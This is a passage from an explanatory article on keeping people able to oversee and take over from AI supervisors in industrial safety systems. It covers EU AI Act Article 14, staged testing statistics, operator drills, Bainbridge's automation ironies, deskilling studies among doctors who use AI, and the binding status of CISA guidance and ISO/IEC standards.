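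- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

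Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed it. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the infrastructure above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Its wording also leaves room for restricted overrides. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" probably doesn't oblige a designer to let one operator cancel a correct emergency response by pressing a button, though no court has settled this. A plant with an AI supervisor could let operators disconnect the supervisor at any time while the fixed protection stays in service, so that stopping the AI wouldn't also stop the quench.

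## Testing the response and keeping people able to take over

When operators disconnect an AI supervisor, the plant depends on its fixed protection and on the operators themselves. Both may have gone years without facing a real demand, and without tests nobody can be sure that they can still respond to one.

### From the simulator to the running plant

Tests should begin where failures are cheap and reach the working plant last. For a learned detector that can open the quench valve, the order might be:

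1. Simulation. Engineers run the detector on thousands of simulated cooling failures, with different recipes, sensor noise and rates of heating. CISA suggests starting with rough simulations, which are quick to repeat, and adding real hardware later.
2. Fault injection. Engineers deliberately break parts that several protections share. They freeze a thermometer at 150 °C, give all the thermometers the same calibration error, cut a common power supply or load the wrong trip limit.
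3. Silent running. The detector reads live data and records when it would have tripped, but it has no connection to the valve. The existing protection stays in charge.
4. Limited release. The detector controls the valve at one or two sites, with the fixed temperature limit still in place.
5. Periodic tests in service. Technicians open the valve and check the sensors at regular intervals for as long as the plant runs.

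Fault injection shows what a fault does, but not how often it happens. The test needs to include a simulated emergency, because a thermometer stuck at its normal reading appears to work until the reactor overheats. It should also reproduce every symptom of the fault, which Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX failed to do.

Silent running is a good way to count false trips. It takes about 30 reactor-years without a false trip to show with 95% confidence that the detector averages no more than one false trip per reactor every ten years. A company with a hundred reactors can collect that much data in under four months, but a trial that runs only in winter won't show how the detector behaves in a heatwave.

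Missed demands are much harder to count. The same hundred reactors lose their cooling only about 20 times a year, so collecting 300 real demands would take 15 years. In some of them, the existing protection would quench the reactor before the new detector could respond.

Periodic tests find faults that develop later. Suppose the quench valve has a 2% chance of sticking in any year, and nobody can tell it has stuck until it has to move. With a yearly test, a stuck valve goes undetected for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. More frequent tests find the fault sooner, but each test might bypass the channel for two hours.

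| Time between tests | Out of action from a hidden fault | Out of action for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 3 months | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.34% |
| 2 months | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 1 month | 0.08% | 0.27% | 0.36% |
| 1 week | 0.02% | 1.19% | 1.21% |

On these figures, weekly tests would leave the reactor slightly worse protected than yearly ones, and a test every two months is about right. But testing the valve doesn't test the detector, which may be unable to recognise a slow rise in temperature even if the valve opens perfectly in every test.

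### What a run of clean tests proves

If a response fails on a fraction p of demands, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/p, which is the basis of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound of 3/n used earlier for joint failures.

| Failure probability to claim | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
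| 0.001 | 3,000 |

One failure raises the number of tests needed to show a failure probability below 0.01 from 300 to about 470. Engineers who fix the fault and continue the old count somewhat overstate the evidence, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

The failure target for a channel also has to cover all of its parts combined. If the target is 0.01 failures per demand and the valve sticks on 1 demand in 200, the detector can fail on at most another 1 in 200, and showing that it meets this limit takes 600 tests without a failure.

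The rule assumes that the tests resemble real demands, but they usually don't in rare conditions. If 1 cooling failure in 10 involves a slow rise in temperature, 300 randomly chosen tests include about 30 slow rises. Passing all 30 shows only that the detector misses no more than about 10% of slow rises. A condition that occurs in 1 demand in 1,000 will be absent from 300 random tests about three times in four. A condition that the simulator's builders never thought of will be absent however many tests are run.

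Engineers can deal with known rare conditions by testing each one separately, with 300 slow rises instead of 30, but unknown conditions are harder to deal with. Many industries collect the evidence that a system is safe in a document called a safety case. The National Academies point out that this approach relies on the system being used in environments similar to those its designers considered.

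If two channels each pass 300 tests, each has an upper bound of 0.01 on its failure probability. Multiplying those bounds to get 0.0001 for the pair isn't justified, because the channels can share faults. Testing the pair together 300 times gives an upper bound of 0.01 for the pair, and supporting the reactor's figure of 0.00108 would take about 2,800 tests without a failure. Even those prove little if the test rig sends both channels perfect readings, because a shared thermometer fault then can't occur. Engineers have to inject the fault to see its effect and use maintenance records to estimate how often it happens.

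After a model update, the detector needs its 600 or 3,000 tests again, though the valve and thermometer results still count. An engineer who changes an ordinary program can often show which functions the change affects and keep the test results for the rest, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any input. The detector also needs new test cases, because a model trained on last year's test failures may pass those cases without having improved on others.

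Frequent updates can make a learned detector impossible to validate. If the supplier changes the model every month, no version lasts long enough to complete a four-month silent run. The plant needs a frozen version and a contract that lets it refuse updates. Even a frozen model can become out of date because, as CISA warns, its accuracy may fall when the production process changes.

### Testing the operator as part of the protection

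With a β of 0.1, both of the reactor's channels fail on 0.00108 of demands. An operator who fails 1 time in 10, independently of the machines, would reduce that to about 0.00011. But suppose the operator's display uses the same thermometers, calibration and power supply as the automatic channels. The shared fault that disables the channels then also hides the emergency from the operator, who fails in 80% of those cases.

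| Backup | Channels fail from a shared cause | Channels fail from separate causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.00108 |
| Operator with an independent display | 0.0001 | 0.000008 | 0.00011 |
| Operator whose display fails with the channels | 0.0008 | 0.000008 | 0.00081 |

The operator now prevents only a quarter of the failures instead of nine-tenths. Nothing about the operator's training or alertness has changed.

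A few drills can reveal this problem. If the display shows what it would show during the shared fault, an operator who fails 10% of the time would fail about once in ten drills, while one who fails 80% of the time would fail about eight times. Most plants probably never run this drill, because a normal exercise begins with a working screen and a clear alarm.

Certifying that the operator is good takes more work. By the rule of three, claiming a failure probability of at most 0.1 requires 30 drills with no failures. Operators who fail 1 time in 10 would fail about 3 of the 30, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 24%. Thirty drills with the same person also provide less evidence than 30 with different people, because that person will learn to recognise the exercise.

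A useful drill starts without warning, sometimes at night, with the AI supervisor's screens switched off, as could happen in a real emergency. The observers decide beforehand what counts as success, such as opening the quench valve within ten minutes of losing cooling, and record how long each step takes. If the operators pass only when a day-shift engineer happens to be in the room, the night shift doesn't have a working fallback.

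### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why people struggle to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is especially hard because something has already gone wrong, and because automation has removed the routine work that used to give operators practice.

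She describes how operators can lose the skill and knowledge they need to take over. Experienced process operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make the process swing back and forth. A once-skilled operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know the plant's current condition in any detail, whereas operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's condition.

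According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a machine where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

In the reactor example, operators are left with little practice. The reactor loses its cooling once in five years, so an operator who works one shift in five would see a real cooling failure about once in 25 years. The two automatic channels handle nearly all of these failures. The operator's help is essential only when both channels fail, which would happen about once in 4,600 years at this one plant.

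Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. The strength of the argument also depends on the task. The reactor's operator can open the quench valve with one button, so fine manual control isn't needed. Recognising that the automatic system has missed a cooling failure is harder, and that skill would suffer from lack of use.

She accepted that some responses should be automatic. She recommended automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap. People can't help when a failure develops within seconds, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the accident would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process at all. Intermediate cases need well-practised people. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because people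 so rarely have to intervene.

### Skill loss among doctors who use AI

Some of the best measurements involving AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the exam.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

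The study wasn't randomised. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The literature review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation and trends over time could explain some of the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

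In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
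| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly from the first period to the last. A moderate loss is still possible, because the 95% interval for the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final period, and one did only 14.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using it. The Polish comparison is more relevant to a safety response because an AI supervisor that fails was probably working shortly before, so its operators will have no time to readjust.

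The doctors may have started searching less carefully, since it seems unlikely that people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience forgot how to recognise adenomas within three months. If so, a message that the AI is off might not help much, because these doctors could already see when it was off.

AI can also help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with AI guidance kept their advantage in tests without it. Those trainees practised the task themselves, whereas a reactor operator mostly watches a machine do it.

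In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These results support Bainbridge's concern about knowledge more than her concern about manual skill.

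### How often people need to practise

Nobody has a well-tested drill interval for people who supervise AI, but research on other skills shows that a year between drills is usually too long. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 papers and found that people lost almost no skill immediately after training, but about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

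In a 2019 trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed CPR excellently, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. The monthly group had only 26 people, and chest compressions are very different from diagnosing a cooling failure, so we can't tell from this trial how often the reactor's operators need a drill.

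Regulations are a rough guide to how often industries consider testing practical, though the intervals they set also reflect cost and custom. American nuclear operators must take an operating test every year, as part of a continuing training programme that lasts up to two years. European airline pilots generally take a simulator check every six months.

An invented example shows how a plant might weigh the choice. Suppose an operator fails 1 time in 10 right after a drill, and the failure rate rises steadily to 4 in 10 after a year without one.

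| Time between drills | Operator's average failure probability | Two channels and operator all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.00027 |
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.00015 |
| 1 month | 0.11 | 0.00012 |

Moving from yearly to quarterly drills brings most of the benefit of more frequent practice. An operator with an independent display and only yearly drills still does better than the 0.00081 that a well-practised operator achieves with a shared display, so the plant should separate the display before paying for monthly drills.

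Some drills can be done without an expensive simulator. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. She thought a very simple simulator could teach a plant's basic behaviour, although learning fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommended also teaching general ways of solving problems. For example, a trainer could give operators a set of conflicting readings that no procedure covers and ask how they would decide whether a reactor is being cooled.

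### What the joint CISA guidance asks for

CISA published its December 2025 guidance jointly with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. It asks owners of infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when an AI system's performance falls too low. It leaves the thresholds themselves to the owner. For a learned controller on the reactor, they might be:

- its thermometer differs from the trip system's by more than 3 °C
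- the recipe or feed is outside the range of its training data
- it takes more than two seconds to respond
- its alarms have been false more than twice in a month
- an operator no longer trusts it and says so

Any of these would switch control to an ordinary fixed controller. The switch can be automatic, but a person should approve the return to AI control, preferably after a period in which the AI runs without its outputs being used.

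The agencies also want owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and ways to bypass or replace it. The procedures need to cover more than the system going offline, because it might keep running but give wrong answers, respond too late or follow an attacker's instructions. Operators need to know which controls and instruments still work in each case. CISA suggests training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

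The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they don't say how often staff should practise. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Models have improved since then, but to claim a failure probability of 0.001, a supplier would still need about 3,000 representative tests of the version on sale, with no failures.

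### Which rules are binding

All the actions in the joint guidance are voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The technical standards are also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires compliance.

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, describes risks and methods and covers the use of AI to design safety functions, but it sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part as requirements for use with the existing functional-safety standards. The second part will offer guidance, according to the proposal in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The third will give examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period on its draft closed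 in April 2026.

Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers AI safety from training data and testing through to monitoring cars in use. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers equipment that fails, and ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but can't handle a particular situation. The distinction matters for learned detectors because a camera model can miss a cyclist even when no part has broken.

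| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Joint CISA guidance | Voluntary advice |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information, with no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development, voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary in form, but regulators often treat them as good practice |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Law, with human oversight duties for listed high-risk uses from December 2027 |

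The distinction between advice and law is less clear in practice than in the table. The American workplace safety regulator, for instance, requires many chemical plants to follow recognised good engineering practice and has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of it. A plant that ignores the standard would have to show that its own approach is sound. The AI documents are too new to have that standing, so for now a regulator is more likely to ask whether an AI supervisor weakens the protection that the older standards already cover.
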